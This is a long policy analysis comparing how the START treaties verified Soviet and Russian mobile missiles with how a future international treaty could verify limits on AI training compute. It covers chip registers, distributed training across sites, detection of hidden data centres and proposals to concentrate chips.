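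To verify a treaty that limited training, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, and the evidence could include a company's models, data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines three technical ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could record their work, separate devices could copy the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure power use to show whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. A small cluster of computers that both sides had secured would analyse the copied data or power measurements, so that inspectors received only the result.

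These devices would stay in the building after the inspectors left, so tamper-evident enclosures matter. Like the seals Fetter and Garwin proposed for missile canisters, an enclosure leaves a mark or a record if someone opens the server, but it cannot stop them. Missile crews seldom had to open a canister, whereas technicians often replace failed chips. Operators might therefore have to swap out whole sealed servers and wait for an inspector before repairing them.

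Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival states could rely on.

| Method | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers, data exchange and base inspections for missiles | Used under START and New START |
| Buddy tag | Prototype, with motion sensors tested beside heavy vehicles |
| Cryptographic escrow of sites | Published design built from standard hash functions |
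| Identity and security features in AI chips | Some versions in commercial use, none proven against a hostile state that owns the chips |
| Location by signal delay | Commercial software for willing owners |
| International chip register | Proposed |
| Tamper-proof server enclosures, network taps and power sensors for treaty use | Proposed, with major research problems unsolved |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get round both the on-chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress, and it calls for pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the designs. Counting chips by hand at sites drawn from a sealed list would need much less new technology. Inspectors could use the counts to check a limit on the number of chips at declared sites, but not to find out how those chips had been used.

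## Undeclared sites and training spread across sites

A developer can link chips at several sites to train a single model, whereas ten SS-25 missiles spread across ten bases could do no more than ten at one base. If a treaty allowed 10,000 chips at each site, a state with 100 sites might be able to use them as one cluster of a million chips. A small data centre is also much harder to recognise than a missile more than 20 metres long, so inspectors could check every declared site and still miss compute at undeclared ones.

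### Why training needs fast links

To train a large model, a developer usually gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups average their results so that all the copies stay identical, then begin the next step.

The groups exchange a lot of data because every parameter has its own change. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one set of changes is about 1.3 terabytes. If a step lasts 10 seconds, each group must exchange on the order of 100 gigabytes a second with the others. A group that only runs the finished model for users needs about 1 megabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times less.

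Low-communication training makes these exchanges less frequent. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Averaging every 100 steps cuts traffic to about a hundredth of what averaging at every step would require, and developers can also compress the data.

But the copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this on a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, with eight workers and links of 100 megabits a second. When the workers exchanged changes every 100 steps, their chips were busy only 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but after training on the same amount of text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, was 28.2 instead of 18.7.

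### The largest runs so far

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of DiLoCo that keeps running when some hardware fails. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre.

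If one site drops out, the run loses only that site's recent work. A state that disperses its compute to survive an attack would therefore have a legitimate reason to adopt the method, even though it would weaken any cap on individual sites.

The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used about 80 times as many, and OpenAI's GPT-5 used nearly 140 times as many, according to an estimate Rahman cites. Newer models have probably used more. But Covenant-72B used about half of the lowest proposed limit on a single run, which is 10²⁴ calculations.

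Large sites with fast links are easier to combine. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, with a total power draw of 10 gigawatts. A cap on the size of each site would not prevent this.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft treaty that would monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman simulated training across sites connected by ordinary internet, none above this threshold. One such site, running alone at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, would need about two and a half years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. In the simulation, two sites of 16 H100s each could together reach it within about two years, using $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ would require $31 million of hardware, and 10²⁶ would require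 $3.8 billion.

The number of calculations overstates how good the resulting model would be. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model no better than one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations in a single well-designed cluster. For the $31 million run, the equivalent figure is 6.4 × 10²⁴. The developer would therefore spend more than 120 times as much on the 10²⁶ run for about three times as much useful computing.

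Rahman based the simulator on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, each with at most 16 billion parameters, and extended the results to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulator's assumptions, which supports the lower estimates. Rahman acknowledges that the figures above 10²⁶ are very uncertain. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that scattered small sites could break the strictest proposed limit, but much weaker that they could match the best models.

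### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

A treaty could try to keep sites from working together by limiting the data that passes between groups of chips. The slow outside links that Scher and Thiergart proposed for groups of 128 chips would work this way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia chips each and proposed a cap of 1 megabyte a second.

| Activity | Traffic between the two machines |
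|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 megabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images for users | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Answering text requests | About 0.01 megabytes a second |

The low-communication test involved training copies of a model with 8 billion parameters and averaging them every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the bursts of traffic.

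Enforcing the cap would slow ordinary training far more than low-communication training. At 2,000 megabytes a second, 10 terabytes takes about an hour and a half to send, but at 1 megabyte a second it would take 116 days. The 100 gigabytes from the low-communication run would take about 28 hours. That delay is severe but perhaps not prohibitive, and better training methods could shorten it. The cap would affect larger models more. A single uncompressed exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks.

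Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the weaknesses of their test. It used only four chips, and the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could falsify the readings. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the cap, so inspectors would need to allow an exception. The cap might also fail to stop reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because most of that work resembles ordinary use. They estimate that a group of 72 chips serving users might need about 1.4 megabytes a second, so a cap for commercial data centres would probably have to be higher.

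A bandwidth cap would make training across sites much more expensive if inspectors could enforce it. In Rahman's simulation, cutting each site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10, slightly above the proposed cap, raised the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But Rahman considers bandwidth limits impractical against hidden sites because there are too many broadband connections to check. Inspectors could use a cap to keep declared sites from training together, but they would need another way to find undeclared sites.

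### Signs of a small data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking declared uses. Cooling equipment is usually the most visible sign of a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare how this equipment changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
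|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | Hardly at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

Some researchers estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Their main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that one public study cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

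Electricity records could reveal a site that draws the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a foreign government would usually need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency looking for smaller sites would have many more legitimate ones to rule out.

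More efficient chips will also make heat and power less useful as signs of an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents after five years, instead of 10,000. Unless detection improved, a site could then have ten times as much compute as it could now and still escape notice.

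Building permits, company documents and sales records can help locate undeclared sites, but they often show who owns a chip and not where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced most of the world's AI chips to companies but located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI was looking only for very large facilities, so a fuller search would find more. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, many data centres below 100 megawatts go unreported and could together hold significant compute.

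Large purchases are another clue. Rahman estimates that matching the training of Llama 3.1-405B with sites below the monitoring threshold would take about $441 million of hardware. A private company in a market economy would find it hard to hide spending on that scale, though a government would probably find it easier.

Scattering chips also means more people know about them. If each person independently has a 1% chance of informing a foreign government in any year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 39% with 50 people and more than 99% with 500. A state would choose loyal staff and threaten to punish anyone who talked, so the real chances could be much lower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

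Rahman rates the main countermeasures separately for states and for other groups.

| Measure | Effectiveness against non-state groups | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but Rahman rates no measure highly against a state, the case that matters most for an arms control treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining several imperfect methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. For example, a state might stop its staff from talking but still leave a trail of purchases.

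### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively hid a site, nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They use the roughly one million chips that may remain untraced worldwide as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single state is unlikely to hold all of those chips, since many probably belong to small companies. But the bound is valid only if the owners of the traced chips still have them, and some chips have been smuggled.

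Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute left no public evidence. The buyers had reason to hide these chips from American officials but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare them if it joined a treaty. The estimate is therefore more useful for judging how many chips can disappear from American records than how many are in secret data centres.

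### A hidden missile and a hidden cluster

One hidden SS-25, with a working launcher and a trained crew, could have destroyed a city without any other missiles, even though it would have added little to a Soviet force with thousands of warheads.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on its size and on what the treaty limits. The table assumes the chips work together at 40% of their rated speed. Training would take longer if the chips were scattered over small sites.

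| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of an illustrative ceiling of 10 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | About 3 days | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | About 7 hours | About 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | About 42 minutes | About a month |

Missing a site with 10,000 chips would hardly matter under a high national ceiling, but it would defeat a treaty with the strictest training limit within days. Such a site could match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in a little over six months. That might give a state a useful model, but probably not an advantage over rivals openly training much larger ones.

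In its proposed agreement, the AI Futures Project accepts that a state might hide about 1.5% of its chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the proposal, the group calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce AI that gave their owner a decisive advantage. This calculation depends on the group's own forecasts of AI progress. The proposal would also let declared AI development continue, so a secret project would be competing against far more compute, whereas it would have no competition under a treaty that stopped all other development.

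A secret site could be useful without training anything, because it could run copies of a model that the state had trained legally. Separate sites could do this without fast links between them. A secret site's share of the state's compute could also rise suddenly in a war, since chips that made up 1% of the total in peacetime might be most of what remained after an attack on the declared sites.

The amount of hidden compute that other states can tolerate will probably fall over time. *Introducing Plan A* warns that better chips and training methods may eventually let a computer the size of one at a university train a dangerous model. States could then no longer rely on verification, because any rival might be hiding a few such computers.

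### Does dispersal make hiding easier?

If a state kept all its AI chips in ten data centres, a foreign agency that learned of AI servers in a provincial warehouse would have good reason to be suspicious. If the state had a thousand declared sites with 1,000 chips each, the warehouse could easily be one of them. Small server deliveries and new cooling units on office roofs would be routine. Dispersal would therefore make evidence of a secret site less informative, even if the state had dispersed its chips only to help them survive an attack.

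A full register of clusters would answer part of this objection. Finding a single unregistered cluster would prove a violation, however ordinary its building looked, just as finding a single untagged missile would under Fetter and Garwin's tagging scheme.

This works best if the register covers individual chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a site below the threshold needs registration only if it works with others as part of a larger cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the owner of a small site could deny doing anything prohibited, and inspectors would then have to prove that the site was connected to the others. They would not have to prove this if every chip had its own entry. MIRI has also added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to the threshold to make networks of small sites harder to build. It says the limit would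 force a cheat to use five times as many sites and nearly double the cost, though Rahman's later paper puts the cost increase at about 50% for a 10²⁵ run.

Even then, an unregistered chip would not always mean that a government had cheated. Perhaps a million chips would be untraced when the register opened, and some would probably belong to companies that had bought them from smugglers or failed to report them. A treaty could give owners a few months to register their chips without penalty, after which the state would be responsible for any unregistered chips inspectors found.

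Someone also has to find an undeclared site before the register can prove anything about it. Suppose 2,000 buildings in a country could plausibly contain a small data centre, and ten of them contain a hidden one. If inspectors chose 15 buildings at random, they would have about a 7% chance of finding at least one hidden site. If informants and purchase records narrowed the list to 100 buildings that included all ten, the chance would rise to about 82%. Inspectors would need access to any suspected building to use this information, but START's suspect-site inspections covered only certain kinds of missile plant.

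The search for undeclared sites is harder if the declared ones are secret too. With an open register, an agency could immediately cross every declared data centre off its list of suspects. If the register were sealed, as in the system designed for North Korea, the agency would have to ask about each building, and the state's answers would reveal which ones were declared sites. A state with a thousand small sites might therefore have to reveal many of them to convince its rivals that it had no others.

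## How well the missile rules worked and why they lapsed

START could not rule out hidden missiles either, but the United States and Russia applied its rules for 15 years. START expired in December 2009, and New START, which kept only some of the rules on mobile missiles, expired in February 2026.

### The disputes over mobile missiles

The most detailed public account of the disputes is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), written for Congress. The Department found that Russia and the three other Soviet successor states had met START's main ceilings by the December 2001 deadline, with 4,894 warheads on deployed ballistic missiles, six below the limit. But it found that Russia had broken several rules for counting and checking mobile missiles.

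At two bases, Russia kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods while it was still building those areas. American inspectors could not carry out their usual checks on these launchers until the two governments agreed a temporary arrangement. Russia later moved all the missiles and launchers away and closed the restricted areas. The Department concluded that Russia had violated Article VI but that the matter was closed.

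Another dispute concerned new launchers, which Russia had to report within five days of their leaving the plant. Russia moved some to an undeclared "break-in" area about 100 kilometres away without reporting them. In 2005 the Department called this a continuing violation. START's resident monitors watched plants that assembled missiles, not those that made only launchers, so the United States probably discovered the practice by satellite or other intelligence.

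The two sides also disagreed about what inspectors could measure. Inspectors had the right to measure a launch canister to confirm which type of missile it held, but Russia did not let them measure SS-24 canisters on trains. The refusal probably concealed little, because an SS-24 already counted as ten warheads and Russia had no reason to pass off a smaller missile as an SS-24. Similar disputes over the single-warhead SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27, mattered more. The governments agreed on a solution for both, but by 2005 they had not applied it to the SS-27.

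Inspectors also sometimes had trouble counting warheads, though the Department did not say this problem was limited to mobile missiles. Russia could cover the reentry vehicles to protect their design, but some covers were so large that inspectors could not tell how many vehicles were underneath. Russia settled some of these cases by letting inspectors use radiation detectors to show that extra objects in the nose of a missile were not nuclear.

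The Department's next compliance report, published in July 2010, concluded that Russia had kept within the main limits for all 15 years, according to *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010). Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, said the two sides had resolved the most significant disputes, including those over the movement of SS-27 launchers and the inspection of warheads. Some issues were still open when START expired. According to The Moscow Times (2010), she called them minor and technical and said both governments had agreed to keep them confidential, so outsiders cannot check her description.

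Gottemoeller also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, in which her own department used the word "violated". She distinguished a violation from cheating, which she said implied an intent to undermine the treaty. That distinction is easier to defend, since none of the disputes the Department made public showed Russia exceeding a main limit.

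Russia's own complaints were that the United States had converted five missile silos in California to hold missile defence interceptors, and that American B-1 bombers might be convertible back to nuclear use. The United States maintained that it had complied fully.

### Inspections and confidence in the count

START allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections a year. Fifteen were for checking declared data and suspect sites, ten for counting warheads and three for sites that a state had removed from its declaration. Other kinds of inspection, such as those after an exercise dispersal, had no fixed yearly number. The United States hosted 30 inspections in 2002 and 30 in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of State.

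Before the Senate voted on New START in 2010, the intelligence agencies gave Congress a formal estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty, but did not publish the estimate. The Congressional Research Service gives public reasons for confidence in the monitoring. When START began, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built, and worried that some were hidden. Fifteen years later it was much less uncertain, because it had counted new missiles leaving the plant, and any missile hidden before 1994 would have been getting old, probably without proper maintenance.

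Opponents of New START also thought the count had worked. A Republican congressional aide told The Washington Times (2009) that American estimates had been "radically bad" before START and other treaties improved them. This shared view is good evidence that the rules gave both Democrats and Republicans confidence in the count of Russian mobile missiles, though it does not prove that Russia hid none.

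### Rules that bound only Moscow

START's limits on basing and movement applied in practice only to the Soviet Union and its successors, because the United States never deployed a mobile ICBM. In return for monitors at Soviet plants, the United States classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it deployed the missile only in silos, and opened the plant at Promontory to Soviet monitors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

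The treaty as a whole was more balanced than its rules on mobile missiles. The United States, for example, had a large bomber force and had to display bombers in the open when Russia asked. But Russian negotiators objected to special treatment for the missiles their country relied on. According to PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), Russia had long held that a treaty should treat all long-range nuclear weapons equally, without classing some as more destabilising than others.

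During the New START talks, Russia was more worried about spare American capacity. The United States had 14 submarines with 24 missile tubes each, and Russian experts calculated that the submarines' missiles could carry more than 2,000 warheads. That alone would have exceeded the new treaty's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia therefore wanted a limit on all launchers, loaded or empty. The United States responded by proposing a limit on spare road-mobile missiles. The final treaty included the limit on launchers but no special limit on mobile missiles.

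In *The New Treaty on Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010), Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, and Arbatov wrote that Russia attached great importance to removing the old limits on where and when mobile missiles could operate. They wrote that Russia had no bargaining chips to exchange for American concessions, which makes its success surprising. Their explanation is that the United States no longer tried to cut particular Russian weapons. It expected Russia's forces to shrink anyway, for economic and technical reasons, and mainly wanted to keep as much transparency as it could.

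The Russian analyst Voitolovskiy (2025) recalls that critics in both countries thought the data exchanges, combined with satellite observation, made the two sides too open. This is closer to a complaint that START had made the launchers easier to target, which Dvorkin and Arbatov did not argue. However, his remark covers all long-range nuclear forces, not mobile launchers specifically.

Russia's own basing choices exposed its launchers more than START's limit on the size of restricted areas did, because the average Russian area covered only about a twentieth of the space that the treaty allowed. A Russian officer could still reasonably have objected that START's declarations showed the Americans exactly which small areas to attack before the launchers left, although American satellites could find the garages without a declaration. Unequal treatment was a stronger argument against the rules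 than vulnerability.

### The monitors leave Votkinsk

On 20 October 2009, American and Russian officials signed documents on how to close the American post at Votkinsk. The post's legal basis ended when START expired on 5 December, before the two governments had finished negotiating a replacement treaty.

American officials disagreed about who was to blame for the loss of the post at Votkinsk. Congressional officials told The Washington Times that the Obama administration said it was "stuck" with an arrangement George W. Bush's administration had made with Russia. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification under Bush, replied that she had sent Russia only a proposal, in November 2008. The proposal left out Votkinsk because the Bush administration intended to limit only warheads, so it did not need to count every missile Russia made. She thought the Obama administration should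 have kept the post once it decided to limit missiles as well.

The record of the talks gives DeSutter some support. PIR Center lists continued monitoring at Votkinsk among the issues still unsettled at the start of October 2009, less than three weeks before officials signed the closing documents, so the Obama administration was apparently still free to ask for the monitors to stay. But Russia had political reasons to refuse. Dvorkin and Arbatov wrote that domestic opinion left Russia's leaders little room to make concessions on inspection, and gave permanent monitoring at Votkinsk as an example.

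The post had also become less useful as Russia built fewer missiles. The Soviet Union produced dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but by 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven a year to its force, according to the Congressional Research Service. One American inspector said that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

However, the monitors left just before Russia planned to introduce a new mobile missile, the RS-24, which carries several warheads. The head of Russia's missile forces had said that assembly and deployment would begin after START expired. The United States therefore lost its ability to count new missiles at the factory gate just as each one was about to carry more warheads.

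### What New START changed

The new treaty dropped most of the rules that applied only to mobile missiles and kept or extended several that applied to both sides' forces.

| Matter | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles leaving the plant | Resident monitors count mobile ICBMs at the gate | No monitors; 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | Separate ceiling of 1,100 | Counted only under the general ceiling of 1,550 |
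| Spare mobile missiles | At most 250 | No limit |
| Spare mobile launchers | At most 110 | Counted in a limit of 800 on all launchers and bombers |
| Size of base areas | Restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometres | No limit on size |
| Exercise dispersals | Notice at the start and end, with inspections afterwards | No notice and no special inspections |
| Display of launchers in the open | On request | Dropped |
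| Serial numbers | Mobile ICBMs | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |

There were fewer inspections under New START than under START, but Russia also had fewer sites open to inspection, perhaps 34 instead of 60, so the number of inspections per site rose slightly, from about 0.47 a year to 0.53. Under New START, inspectors could also check the declared data and count the warheads on one chosen missile in a single visit, which had taken two separate inspections under START. In New START's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

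Notices became simpler too. Dvorkin and Arbatov counted 42 types in New START, down from 152. They thought the two sides' long experience of watching each other's forces under START had made much of the older detail unnecessary.

### The critics' case and the reply

*New START* (2010), by a working group set up by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, made the broadest case against these changes. The group argued that verification should become stricter as forces shrink, because each hidden weapon is then a larger share of the total. The treaty had instead loosened verification. The group thought that without monitors or limits on base areas, Russia could build extra mobile missiles and keep them almost anywhere in the country.

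The group cited the disputes under START as evidence. Russia had kept SS-25s for long periods in places very unlike their normal bases, which suggested that it could also operate a secret force away from them. Earlier, in 1984, the Reagan administration suspected that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed the SS-16, its first mobile ICBM, but could not settle the question with American satellites and other sensors.

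The inference from the SS-25s is only partly convincing. Those launchers showed that a crew does not need a standard garage, but the United States knew where they were and eventually inspected them. The group also thought that another case like the undeclared break-in area would probably go undetected under New START, since monitoring at the plant gate had ended. But the gate monitors had counted missiles, and that dispute was about launchers, so ending the monitoring probably made little difference to the chance of detecting a similar case.

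Reloads were a more serious gap. Christopher Ford of New Paradigms Forum pointed out that New START limited deployed missiles and all launchers, but not missiles in storage or the warheads on them, so a mobile launcher could have several spare missiles nearby. Dvorkin and Arbatov noted that New START kept the ban on rapid reloading. Spare missiles also had serial numbers and declared locations that inspectors could check, so a large stock of spares would be visible, though still legal.

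Ford also suggested that the treaty might exempt missiles on trains, even a railcar with a missile on board. The treaty defined a mobile launcher as including the self-propelled vehicle that carries it, but a railcar needs a locomotive to pull it. However, the treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher, which Ford also quoted, covered any device for holding and firing an ICBM, which would seem to include a loaded railcar. Ford invited corrections to his reading. The gap mattered only if Russia put missiles on trains again.

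Defenders of the rules argued that the serial numbers, notices and inspections worked together, because an unlisted missile found at a base or storage site would prove a violation. Critics replied that Russia supplied the list of numbers, so the United States could not be sure that every number was unique.

The 48-hour notice was only a declaration, but it could make satellite monitoring more effective. If a satellite photographed a missile leaving the plant and Russia had sent no notice, the photograph would be evidence of cheating. However, unlike the monitors, satellites do not watch a plant continuously. Before START, the pace of work at Soviet plants also made it hard to tell which vehicles carried missiles. The Congressional Research Service expected missiles to be easier to identify at the slow Russian production rates of 2010.

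The low production rate also limited how much Russia could gain by cheating. If it had secretly doubled its output of six or seven missiles a year for a decade, it would have had about 65 extra missiles, or 9% of the 700 missiles and bombers it could deploy. At four warheads each, they would have added 260 warheads, or 17% of the warhead ceiling. That would have been a substantial violation, but Russia would have needed to hide it from satellites and informants for ten years. The defenders' case was therefore reasonable at 2010 production rates, but it would have been much weaker if Russia had gone back to building dozens of missiles a year.

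### Suspension and expiry

New START survived the first stage of the war in Ukraine. Both governments published updated totals on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and they continued to exchange notices about their launchers, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States responded by suspending inspections and withholding its twice-yearly data, its notices on the status and location of its forces, and the flight data from its missile tests. US national security adviser Jake Sullivan offered to hold talks, without preconditions, on what should follow the treaty. Russia reportedly declined that December.

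The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. After that, no treaty required either country to limit its long-range nuclear missiles, report the serial numbers of its mobile ones or admit inspectors to missile bases. Each could still use its own satellites, but it had no agreed list to check the images against.

Old records have also lost much of their value. The Congressional Research Service judged in 2011 that START's data would stay useful as long as the weapons it described remained in service. Russia retired its last SS-25 regiment in December 2023, so the American count of those missiles is of little use in assessing the present force.

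START's rules on mobile missiles lapsed when the treaty expired, because Russia wanted to drop them and the United States no longer thought most of them essential. The rules that survived in New START stopped working when relations between the two governments collapsed. The known disputes over mobile missiles did not end either treaty.

### Who would carry the burden for compute

A compute treaty between the United States and China could also place most of its burden on one side, and which side would depend on the rule. Epoch AI's figures imply that five American companies control about 13 million H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million in China. If owners had to register and report every chip, those five companies would have about seven times as much to report as all the owners in China.

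Equal inspection quotas would be harder on China. If all these chips were in sites of 10,000 chips each, and all the American companies' sites were in the United States, there would be about 1,300 American sites and 180 Chinese ones. With 18 inspections a year on each side, as under New START, inspectors could visit 10% of the Chinese sites but only 1.4% of the American ones. China could object that it was revealing about seven times as large a share of its potential targets each year.

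A special rule for small, scattered sites would most resemble START's basing rules. If China dispersed its chips to protect them while American companies kept building very large data centres, the rule would apply almost entirely to China. Chinese negotiators could then argue, as Russian negotiators did, that a treaty should not single out the form of protection their country relies on.

Factory monitoring has a similar problem. China would have to open its own chip plants, but most of the plants that make American companies' chips are in Taiwan. The United States could offer access to Micron's memory plants or Nvidia's shipping records in return. China might also have to register smuggled chips, and would want a promise that American officials would not use the register to enforce export controls.

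New START offers one way to make such rules more acceptable. It extended serial numbers beyond mobile missiles, so the United States had to number its own forces too. A compute treaty could likewise register every AI chip, at both large and small sites.

But rules that treat both sides equally can reduce what each side learns. In the New START talks, Russia objected to sharing data from all missile tests because it was testing new missiles while the United States was testing only old ones. The two sides agreed to share data from equal numbers of tests, up to five a year, and each side could choose which of its own tests to include. The Heritage Foundation predicted that Russia would share data only on its ageing missiles. If each state could choose which data centres to open to inspection, it would probably choose the least revealing ones.

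When a rule burdens one side more, that side needs something in return for as long as the burden lasts. The United States kept its access to Votkinsk for more than eight years after Russia lost its own monitoring rights in Utah, but that access ended with START, and New START did not restore it. In return for heavier inspections, the United States could let China buy a set number of advanced chips each year, and stop the sales if China expelled the inspectors. Many American politicians would oppose that, because the chips would add to the Chinese compute that the treaty was meant to limit.

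## Concentrate or disperse: proposals for limiting compute

A compute treaty would also have to settle where states may keep the chips it allows them. START let the Soviet Union keep its mobile missiles hard to attack as long as American inspectors could count them. One detailed draft of a compute treaty would instead gather nearly all AI chips in places that rival states know about and could disable.

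### Gathering the chips together

The draft, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, requires states to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility they have declared to an international technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them. Governments would have to move the chips from clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

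These rules leave little room for dispersal. States could not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor, and the technical body could order a state to use fewer sites. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. START required only 24 hours' notice before a launcher relocated, and none before a dispersal in a crisis. The draft does let a state move chips in an emergency and report the move as soon as practicable. A government that feared an attack might use this exception to scatter its chips, though its rivals would probably suspect it of breaking the treaty.

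Scher and colleagues want the chips kept together partly because inspectors cannot yet tell what a chip is doing without physical access to it. They estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring features secure enough to resist a capable state. States would then need more time to build the features into new chips or refit old ones. After that, inspectors might be able to monitor chips remotely, and states might no longer have to centralise them.

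Their other reason for concentrating chips is the risk of breakout, in which a state abandons the agreement. Chips in a few known places are easier to watch, and easier to disable if that happens. Remote monitoring would let inspectors check scattered chips but would not make them easier to destroy. The draft mentions a remote off switch, which would achieve much the same thing as destroying them, but a state that had dispersed its chips to survive a war would hardly want its rival to be able to turn them off.

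Gathering the chips would also take longer than the 120 days the treaty text gives states to find and consolidate every cluster above the threshold. Under the schedule in an appendix, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could break a training limit fastest. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages might give states more chances to hide chips.

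### Deterrence by sabotage

The draft treaty explicitly allows states to attack data centres to enforce it. If a party had credible evidence that another state was trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity, it could sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. Force would be a last resort, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

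The purpose is to convince governments that a breakout would fail, so they do not attempt one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar threat, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being ready to sabotage each other's projects. Dispersing compute weakens any such threat because a rival would need many more successful strikes to stop the work.

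Scher and colleagues want every large cluster to be open to attack, because they believe that anyone who builds superintelligence endangers everyone. START's negotiators had the opposite aim, since each side had some interest in the other's missiles being able to survive a first strike. A survivable force gives its owner less reason to fire early in a crisis.

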